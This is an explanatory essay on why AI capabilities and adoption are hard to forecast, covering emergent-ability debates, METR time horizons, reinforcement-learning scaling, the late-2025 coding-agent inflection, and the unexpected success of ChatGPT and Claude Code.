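GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of whether it paid off. Larger models had been getting worse at this, so extrapolation would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4. The published predictions also did not cover GPT-4's most famous result, a score in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%.

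### Why a known loss leaves the abilities open

A year before that report, researchers at Anthropic explained in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) how a model's loss could be predictable while its abilities were not. Loss is an average over a wide variety of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. The paper compared this to the weather, where the average temperature of a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a particular day. Amodei and Clark both co-wrote the paper, so they had described this kind of surprise years before they talked about their own.

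An invented example shows how little an ability may affect a model's average loss. Suppose one in every 100,000 tokens of the test text is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses each digit at random has a loss of about 2.3 on those tokens. A larger model that gives the right digit a 95% chance has a loss of only 0.05 on them. The larger model has learned to add, but this has lowered its overall loss by about 0.00002, too little to notice on a chart.

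The ability to do arithmetic appeared suddenly in larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. Gopher's scores on MMLU followed a similar pattern. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing would give 25%, and the full model scored 60%. In a family of Google models that wrote short programs, a hundredfold increase in size brought very little improvement, but the next doubling, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, raised the success rate from 6% to 13%.

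Another difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of abilities to forecast. A language model accepts any text as input, so its developer may not know it can do something until a user tries it. Ganguli's team was surprised to find that ordinary language models could work as simple recommendation systems and improved at it as they grew. Players of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, discovered that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject.

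### The dispute over emergent abilities

An emergent ability is one that seems absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of examples, including unscrambling the letters of a word and answering questions in Persian. Some techniques also seemed emergent. For instance, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering did not beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems until models had about 100 billion parameters.

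Even the people who know a model best can misjudge what is holding it back. Given a single example, the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault and suggested trying a different one at a similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

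Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. They thought better training data could make an ability appear in a smaller model, so its threshold was not fixed. They also warned that the way tasks were scored might create some of the jumps. On six tasks where small models seemed to make no progress, the models had been assigning steadily higher probability to the right answers.

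Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) built a full argument on this point in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* According to Quanta Magazine, the work began when Schaeffer, then a graduate student, noticed that a model's performance seemed to change with how people measured it. If a model's loss on a token is L, it gives the right token a probability of p = e^−L, which rises smoothly as the loss falls. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^10.

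| Loss per token | Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.22 | 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

In the same models, the average number of correct tokens rises steadily from 5 to 9.9, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't true of real answers (a mistake in carrying a digit can spoil the next digit too), but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it still roughly reproduced the published jumps.

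They tested the idea on GPT-3 and related models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. They also gave the models many more problems and found that even the small ones scored above chance. This is easy to miss on a short test, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

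The pattern extended beyond arithmetic. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One gives a point only for an exact match, and the other only when the model assigns the highest probability to the correct multiple-choice option. The researchers also made "emergent" abilities appear in image models, where nobody had reported them, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

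But people often need the whole answer to be right. If one digit of an account number is wrong, the payment fails. Snell, Wallace and colleagues make this objection in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), noting that the measure that matters in practice or for policy may be all-or-nothing. In such cases the jump is real for the user, even if it results from gradual improvement.

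Knowing that per-token accuracy improves smoothly helps a forecaster, but small errors in predicting it grow over a longer answer. Suppose a forecaster expects each token to be right 90% of the time, and the true figure turns out to be 95%. For a ten-token answer in which every token must be right, the forecaster predicts 35% success and the model achieves 60%.

The way tests are scored may not explain every jump either. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in each language, models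 did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

For the two exam tests, Du and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, which also counts the probabilities given to wrong answers, did improve before the threshold, but they argued that such an improvement does not always mean a model is better at the task. Their conclusion conflicts with Schaeffer's finding that switching to the Brier score made the jumps disappear for one of Google's model families. Whether a threshold remains may well depend on the task.

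A threshold in loss would be useful to a forecaster who knew it in advance, since loss is predictable, but researchers found the value of 2.2 by looking at models that had already passed it. Developers also cannot apply that number to models trained on a different mixture of text or with a different way of dividing text into tokens.

### Predicting scores before a model exists

Researchers have looked for earlier signs of an ability in the models that already exist. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training anything and used the published scores of 77 models from 21 families. Their method has three steps:

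1. Reduce each model's scores on standard benchmarks to three numbers, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming. These three accounted for about 97% of the variation among models, and the first alone for nearly 80%.
2. Within each family, relate these numbers to training compute. They rise in a straight line each time compute multiplies by a fixed amount, but some families get more ability from the same compute than others.
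3. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts the three numbers into a score on a harder task.

The researchers fitted the curves to the weaker models and tested them on the stronger ones. The method accurately predicted several abilities that Wei's team had called emergent, sometimes from models that performed barely better than chance. Plotting nearly a hundred models instead of the usual handful showed that what had looked like a leap was a steep but continuous curve. The researchers also predicted GPT-4's score on agent tasks using only clearly weaker models.

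GPT-4 was already on sale by then, so this was a test on withheld data more than a forecast. Ruan and colleagues therefore published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up for the emergent tasks they had used as examples. But the method needs either a new model's ordinary benchmark scores or knowledge of how efficiently its family turns compute into ability. A forecaster can use it to judge that a model with certain scores will probably be good at agent tasks, but not to predict when someone will build that model.

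Fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of one task, offers another way to predict when models will acquire an ability. Snell and colleagues found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear earlier. They fine-tuned a small model on varying numbers of examples, recorded the loss at which it began to beat chance each time, and extended the trend back to almost no examples. This gave an estimate of when larger models would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

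The estimate was close on all four benchmarks. To see how early the method could predict an ability, they then removed the best of their small models one by one until it failed. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the method still worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. On the other two benchmarks, both language tests, it needed about half. They acknowledged that this fell far short of the thousandfold range in OpenAI's GPT-4 test, which covered only problems that small models could already solve.

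If a company's training compute grew fourfold a year, a twofold margin would give six months' warning, a fourfold margin a year, and a thousandfold margin about five years. Developers would therefore have about five years' warning of abilities that have already begun to appear, but a year or less for those that have not.

Multiple-choice results are harder to predict, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that a model places on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a 40% chance. If it gives each of the three wrong answers 20%, it chooses correctly, but if it gives one of them 45%, it chooses wrongly. A forecaster would therefore have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one.

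Simple extrapolation often fails on downstream tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other tasks, scores got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to fit a curve, or had no trend.

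Small changes in method could also alter the result. One set of training data seemed to produce better models for a question-answering task when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but the other set seemed better when loss was measured on computer code. Performance on a test of common sense followed an irregular curve in one research project and a regular one in another, which had set up the questions differently.

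The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and models, and some of the failures reflect problems with measurement, so it isn't the share of all useful abilities that people can predict. In one project, a reading test showed no trend because the models were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared in another project that covered a wider range. The finding still means that forecasters should check each task for a regular trend before extending that trend.

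In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues accept both these failures and the finding by Du's team that models with the same loss have the same abilities. They rely on evidence that this is true of models trained on the same data, even if the models differ in size or design. But researchers may still have to train a model to a given loss to find out which abilities go with it. And if a company changes its training data between models, the relationship between loss and abilities may no longer hold.

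### Reinforcement learning is harder to extrapolate

All of these laws concern pretraining, but much of what recent models can do comes from the reinforcement learning that follows it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described the methods for scaling it up as still "more art than science". They ran experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, where one GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for an hour, and fitted this curve to the results:

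R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R is the share of problems the model solves after training with compute C. R₀ is the share at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and b is 1. It reaches 40% when C equals C_mid, 50% at three times that compute and 56% at nine times. The score levels off as it nears the ceiling, whereas pretraining loss keeps falling slowly over a huge range of compute.

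Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run and extended it to 100,000. The model's scores followed it closely. Extending the curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours also worked for a larger model. The training and test questions came from the same collection of math problems, whose answers a computer can check.

The ceiling depended on the training method. Storing some of the model's final calculations more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while several other popular changes affected only how quickly the model approached it. Some methods that looked better early in training ended up worse. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a flattening curve alone whether the technique is near its limit or an engineer will find a small correction that raises the ceiling.

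Two studies from October 2026 extend this evidence. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' compute budgets. Before that, the results fit a simpler rule just as well, with each doubling of compute adding about the same number of points. Extrapolating to as much as twice the compute was highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning, where training is noisier. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* predicted results across up to a hundredfold increase in compute, but in two video-game environments rather than with language models. The choice of score mattered there too, as Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, were much easier to predict than average points per game.

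The published tests for language models therefore cover a doubling or tripling of compute, while those for pretraining loss cover a ten-thousandfold increase. Companies have been making much larger increases than two or three times. Khatri's team noted that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in its predecessor, o1. The coding agents that became widely useful in late 2025 rely on coding and planning, and the public evidence is less reliable for those skills than for mathematics.

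## How gradual improvement becomes sudden usefulness

Programmers had been using coding agents for most of 2025, but around the end of the year many of them concluded within a few weeks that the tools now worked. Benchmark scores showed no comparable jump. Steady improvement can produce an inflection point, a short period in which AI goes from rarely useful to widely useful for some kind of work. This happens because people hand over a job when that takes less effort than doing it themselves, so their use of a tool doesn't rise in proportion to its capability.

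### When handing over a job starts to pay

Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the result is wrong, she needs another 80 minutes, because she has to untangle the agent's work as well as do her own. If the agent succeeds with probability p, handing over the job costs her on average

20 + 80 × (1 − p) minutes

If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, delegating the job takes the programmer 76 minutes on average, so she does it herself. At 50%, delegating takes 60 minutes, the same as doing the job herself. At 90%, it takes 28 minutes. A programmer with many such jobs therefore switches from delegating none to delegating all as the success rate passes 50%, even though the agent's ability doesn't jump at that point.

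Long jobs make the change steeper, because small gains at each step compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. Raising its reliability at each step by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, raises its completion rate to 90%. In the example, the first agent would lengthen a 60-minute job to about 71 minutes, and the second would shorten it to 28. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so their success falls less sharply on long jobs than this calculation implies, but learning to correct mistakes has much the same effect as making fewer of them.

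The break-even point, the success rate above which an agent is worth using, varies widely between jobs. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may be worth using if a computer can check each answer in a second and a failure wastes only some compute. But a 99% success rate may be too low for a job where a mistake could delete a customer's records. Jobs with similar break-even points become worth giving to an agent at about the same time, and programming includes many similar jobs.

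### How METR measures time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to track how long a job AI can manage. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Measuring it takes four steps:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.
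2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
3. It gives each model tools and runs it six times on every task.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, α reflects the model's ability and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). In an invented example with t in minutes, α = 5 and β = 1, the model's 50% horizon is 32 minutes and its 80% horizon only about 12.

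People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

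The original work found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Period | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
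| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, although the models were largely the same.

METR released another version in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes in March 2023. Reaching 40 hours three and a half years later took a little over nine doublings, or one every four and a half months.

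### Criticisms of the measure

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizon has grown exponentially. But since difficulty hardly rises over one range of task lengths, it may also rise unusually slowly, or unusually fast, among tasks longer than any METR has tested.

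The data are also thinnest for long tasks. METR's January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. As models came to solve most of the tasks, METR (2026) warned that its results were growing more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

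The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR's method treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than other people by the typical difference between individuals, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would also raise horizons by 28–47%.

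A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR's testers also start with no knowledge of the project, like new hires, so someone who already knows the codebase might need far less than the stated time. METR itself rejects the reading that its chart is evidence AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share it as such.

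Companies have begun to publish figures for their own work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how agents were speeding up the company's researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models, so a single average would be of little use to a manager in either group.

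*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with Naam's estimates for work inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolation, which is not a METR measurement, gives 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but even a large correction for that would leave a wide gap.

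Some of the gap probably comes from judgement, which developers find hard to train because no program can score it. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But the best models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", so this ability may also be approaching the point where it becomes useful.

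### Why a steady trend leaves the date open

Even if the horizon grows exponentially, a forecaster still needs to know what horizon some kind of work requires to predict when agents will take it over. If that requirement is uncertain by a factor of ten, the date is uncertain by log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. That is about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 23 months if it doubles every seven.

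The doubling time is also uncertain. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in December 2026 and the job needs somewhere between 160 hours (a working month) and 1,600. The lower target is two doublings away and the upper one is 5.3. Agents would reach them in eight and 21 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and in 14 and 37 months if it doubles every seven. The date could therefore be anywhere from August 2027 to January 2030, even though the forecaster has assumed a perfectly smooth curve.

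The required success rate matters as much as the length of the job. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple rule under which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Under this rule, an agent that completes 40-hour jobs half the time would complete jobs of about 35 minutes 99% of the time. Its horizon would have to grow about 69-fold to reach 99% reliability on the 40-hour jobs, which would take six more doublings, or about two years at four months each. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

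Even a one-year forecast of the horizon depends heavily on the doubling time. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Doubling every seven months would take it to 16 hours in a year, and doubling every four months would take it to 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives her original median forecast for the end of the year as 24 hours and her 80th percentile as 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was almost as uncertain as her forecast, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

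### The coding agents of November 2025

Early in 2025, AI coding tools could still slow skilled people down. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. By August, progress looked fast but steady. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by then was a real possibility, and noted that the year had brought no very large jumps.

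Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that he had not been a daily user of Claude Code, Anthropic's nine-month-old coding agent, because he had to correct it too often for it to save him time. With Opus 4.5, it generally got things right the first time. He noticed a similar change in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the GPT-5.1 models released the same month.

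Other accounts describe the same change but date it slightly differently. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he allowed for a number of exceptions. Willison (2026) reproduced the remark in February. Greg Brockman also dated the improvement to December. He reported that engineers at OpenAI had previously used Codex for jobs such as writing tests, and that it now wrote essentially all of their code.

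Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said on December 27 that he had contributed 259 sets of changes to shared code in the previous thirty days (quoted in Willison, 2025). These added about 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line. A year before, Claude had struggled with simple commands and worked for only seconds or minutes at a time.

METR's measurements show how little the underlying skill had to change. On its newer set of 228 tasks, the horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November, a factor of 1.5. At the doubling time of 196 days, three and a half months of ordinary progress would have produced almost the same increase. On the older set of 170 tasks, the horizon roughly doubled, from 138 to 289 minutes, which is faster than the trend but still far smaller than a change from not working to working.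 The uncertainty is large on both sets. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on the newer tasks ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

In hindsight, the break-even point for much everyday programming was near a time horizon of four or five hours on METR's scale. An observer in August could have predicted Opus 4.5's horizon quite well by extending the trend. But they could not have known from the trend that a horizon of 320 minutes would reach the break-even point when 214 minutes had not.

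### Other explanations for the jump

The software around the models may explain part of the jump in usefulness. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, based on six to nine months of heavy use of coding agents, describes the jump as oddly timed, since it seemed to come weeks after Opus 4.5 was available, and suggests that a small change to the product may have caused it. Surrounding software does affect measured performance. When METR moved from one testing system to another, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while Opus 4.5's fell slightly, from 289 to 270. As a result, Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.4 times Sonnet 4.5's to 1.6 times.

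But Opus 4.5 kept a clear lead under both systems, neither of which was Claude Code. A change to Claude Code could not explain why OpenAI's separate product improved at about the same time. Cherny's thirty days began on about November 27, three days after the release, so at least one expert user did not have to wait for a later update, though he had built Claude Code and knew better than anyone how to use it.

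Free time is another possible explanation. In *November Inflection*, Martin Fowler (2026), who writes about software development, argues that the Christmas break reinforced the change because people who were usually too busy could try the new models. Willison similarly says that he and many others experimented in December and were ready to use the agents for real work in January. The break accounts well for the burst of enthusiasm in the new year, but not for what people found when they tried the tools, or for Willison's comparison with earlier models he had already tested.

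People may also have been slow to recognise an ability that already existed. Fowler quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last code by hand in late 2025 without realising that it marked a transition. Some programmers could probably have stopped coding by hand that summer, with GPT-5. But the Interconnects writer, already a heavy user, still noticed a recent jump, which suggests the delay was mostly a matter of weeks.

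The most likely explanation is that ordinary progress took the models past the break-even point for many jobs in November, and the holidays led many people to discover this at about the same time. Most of the evidence is testimony from enthusiasts, two of whom worked for companies that sell the tools. Such testimony can be unreliable, since the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed. Still, the reports come from users of competing products and describe changes in how they spent their days, as well as how they felt about it.

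### Willison's inflection points in 2026

Willison identifies two more inflection points in the following year. The next came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5. If he gave it a goal and the right tools, the model would try one approach after another until it solved the problem. Asked to help with a display fault in a web browser, it built its own way of taking screenshots and its own logging server to find the cause. Users had the model for only three days before US export controls effectively banned it, and they got it back on July 1. A government decision therefore delayed when people could rely on a model that was already finished and on sale.

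The other concerned 3D modelling and video games in September and October. In August, Fable 5 had built Willison a game that looked convincing but played poorly, and an OpenAI model had made a better version that was dull after 90 seconds. Willison, an expert who tests new models constantly, concluded that designing a fun game remained a human skill, and he reassured an audience of this in a talk he published on September 27. Anthropic had released a model that could do it, Claude Opus 5.5, five days earlier. When he later told that model to make a dull strategy game much more fun, it spent 12 hours playing and rebalancing the game, and the result kept him entertained.

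In late November Willison could not decide whether Claude Fable 5.2 was another inflection point or an ordinary improvement. He was getting far more done with it and thought it might be able to build any software he could clearly describe. Whether a model is an inflection point depends on how people's work changes over several months, so he may need those months to decide.

These are one programmer's judgements, drawn largely from his own projects. But one would expect several inflection points in a year if skill rises steadily and different kinds of work need different levels of it. Each model reaches some of those levels, and people notice the ones that matter to their own work.

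### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

An ability can also cross a threshold that its developer was not trying to reach. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for a general release, so it offered the model only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. According to Willison, the model could find security flaws and work out how to exploit them. Fable 5, released to the public in June, was a version of Mythos that refused security work.

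Anthropic said it had not specifically trained Mythos to hack, and that the ability followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Outsiders cannot check the company's training data, but the explanation is plausible, because a programmer who understands software well enough to repair it also understands much of what an attacker needs to know. The company could therefore have expected hacking to improve along with coding without knowing which model would first hack well enough to be dangerous.

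Estimates of general ability gave little warning that Mythos's developer would decide to withhold it. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos, against about 12 for Opus 4.6, based on the relation between overall benchmark scores and METR's horizons in earlier models. That increase of a third looks modest. Nobody can check the prediction closely, because when METR added Mythos to its chart in May, it said its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

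Compounding may explain how a modest general improvement could matter so much. Exploiting a flaw can require a series of steps that all have to work, as in the 100-step job. An attacker also loses little when an attempt fails, so a model becomes useful for attacks at a much lower success rate than it would need to do an employee's work.

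## Why commercial breakthroughs were misjudged

A developer can measure what a model can do before releasing it. Demand is harder to measure in advance, because it depends on whether millions of people understand what the product is for, accept its price, trust it, and prefer it to what competitors offer. Any of these can change while the model stays the same. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and VentureBeat reported that more than a hundred business customers had doubts about staying. Anthropic's revenue in the next quarter still more than doubled, although someone who knew only about the declaration and the customers' doubts would probably have forecast a drop in sales.

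Word of mouth makes forecasts especially fragile. Suppose 1,000 people try a product on its first day, and each user persuades r others, on average, to try it. As long as r is below 1, the total number of users will be

1,000 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the product ends up with 2,000 users. At 0.9 it gets 10,000, and at 0.99 it gets 100,000. If r is above 1, the number grows until there are few new people left to persuade. A company that estimates r at 0.9 when it is really 0.99 will expect a tenth of the users it gets, and it could not distinguish the two values by running a trial with a few dozen testers.

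### ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the new part was a free website where anyone could talk to the model. OpenAI had finished training the model, which belonged to its GPT-3.5 series, early that year, and developers could already pay to use close relatives of it in their own software.

OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) traces the project to a team that wanted to use reinforcement learning to make models better at doing what users asked. A chatbot suited this because users' replies show whether an answer was good. But the first testers weren't sure what to talk to it about, so OpenAI tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions instead. That also proved difficult, partly because the company lacked the right data. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described the public release as almost a last resort and admitted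 he hadn't known whether it would work.

He told Forbes more bluntly that "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn. It changed its mind in November, after the specialised versions failed to catch on with its own staff and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a wave of interest in AI.

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but Brockman announced a million users within five days. This account comes from one employee cited in Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's Atlantic article *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (the passage appears in Willison (2023)). The article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. In January 2023, Altman said he would have expected "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything",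 roughly in line with the highest guess.

OpenAI's conduct at the time supports its claim to have been surprised, even though surprise makes a good story for a company. In a Verge article that techyes (2024) reproduces, staff recall that users in Japan crashed the site within hours of the launch, while the researchers slept. If OpenAI had expected a million users in a week, it would probably have prepared more servers.

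People at OpenAI have offered several explanations of what they missed. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told MIT Technology Review that people who work on the models all the time forget how surprising they can be to outsiders. Altman similarly told investors that an AI system impresses people in the first demonstration, but that by the hundredth they have seen its weaknesses. OpenAI's staff had long since reached that point. Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, recalls that the model couldn't even do arithmetic. The staff were right about its weaknesses, but most of the public had never had a fluent conversation with a computer, and they were impressed enough by their first one to tell their friends.

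The testers' confusion also mattered less than OpenAI had thought. John Schulman, one of the company's co-founders, had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become mainstream. In the days after the release, his Twitter feed filled up with screenshots of other people's conversations. Anyone who didn't know what to ask could get ideas from these screenshots. A private test in which few people see each other's results can't reproduce this, so the trial probably led OpenAI to underestimate ChatGPT for reasons that had little to do with its quality.

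Even after the launch, OpenAI's commercial forecasts were too low. In documents that Kahn saw in January 2023, the company forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024, more than thirty times its 2022 revenue of just under $30 million. In September 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion for that year, nearly four times the earlier forecast.

### Claude Code

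Anthropic had long bet on coding, but it found its most successful product largely by accident. Boris Cherny joined the company in September 2024 and wrote a small program to learn how outside developers connect to its models. He ran it in a terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands, so that he wouldn't have to design an interface. When he let the model run commands on his computer and asked what music he was listening to, it wrote a script that looked up the answer in his music player. Cherny told this story in a podcast interview transcribed by Versolexis.

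In another interview, reproduced by hoctroviet, Cherny called Claude Code "not intentional at all." Anthropic already had an in-house coding research project called Clide, but it took about a minute to start.

Boris Cherny's first internal post about the Claude Code prototype got two likes, according to weihaoqu's *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*. He kept working on it for a couple of months, and Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* reports that 20% of Anthropic's engineers used the first internal version on the day it came out. Use rose so fast that Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use it. Yet the public launch in February 2025 was "not immediately a hit". At that point the tool wrote perhaps 10% of Cherny's own code.

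Claude Code reached annualised revenue of $1 billion within six months of its full launch in mid-2025, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to VentureBeat. In early 2026 it accounted for 4% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*. In Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, Cherny recalls that growth kept accelerating because each new model made the tool better and brought in more users.

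Cherny attributes the success to Anthropic building for "the model six months from now". If that was a forecast, it got the direction right but the date too early. Claude began writing all of his code only after the coding threshold of November 2025, about 14 months after the prototype and nine after the launch. Anthropic correctly expected that models would become good at coding and that people would pay for this, but it did not foresee the form of the product. Cherny told Platformer that "no one thought it would be in a terminal".

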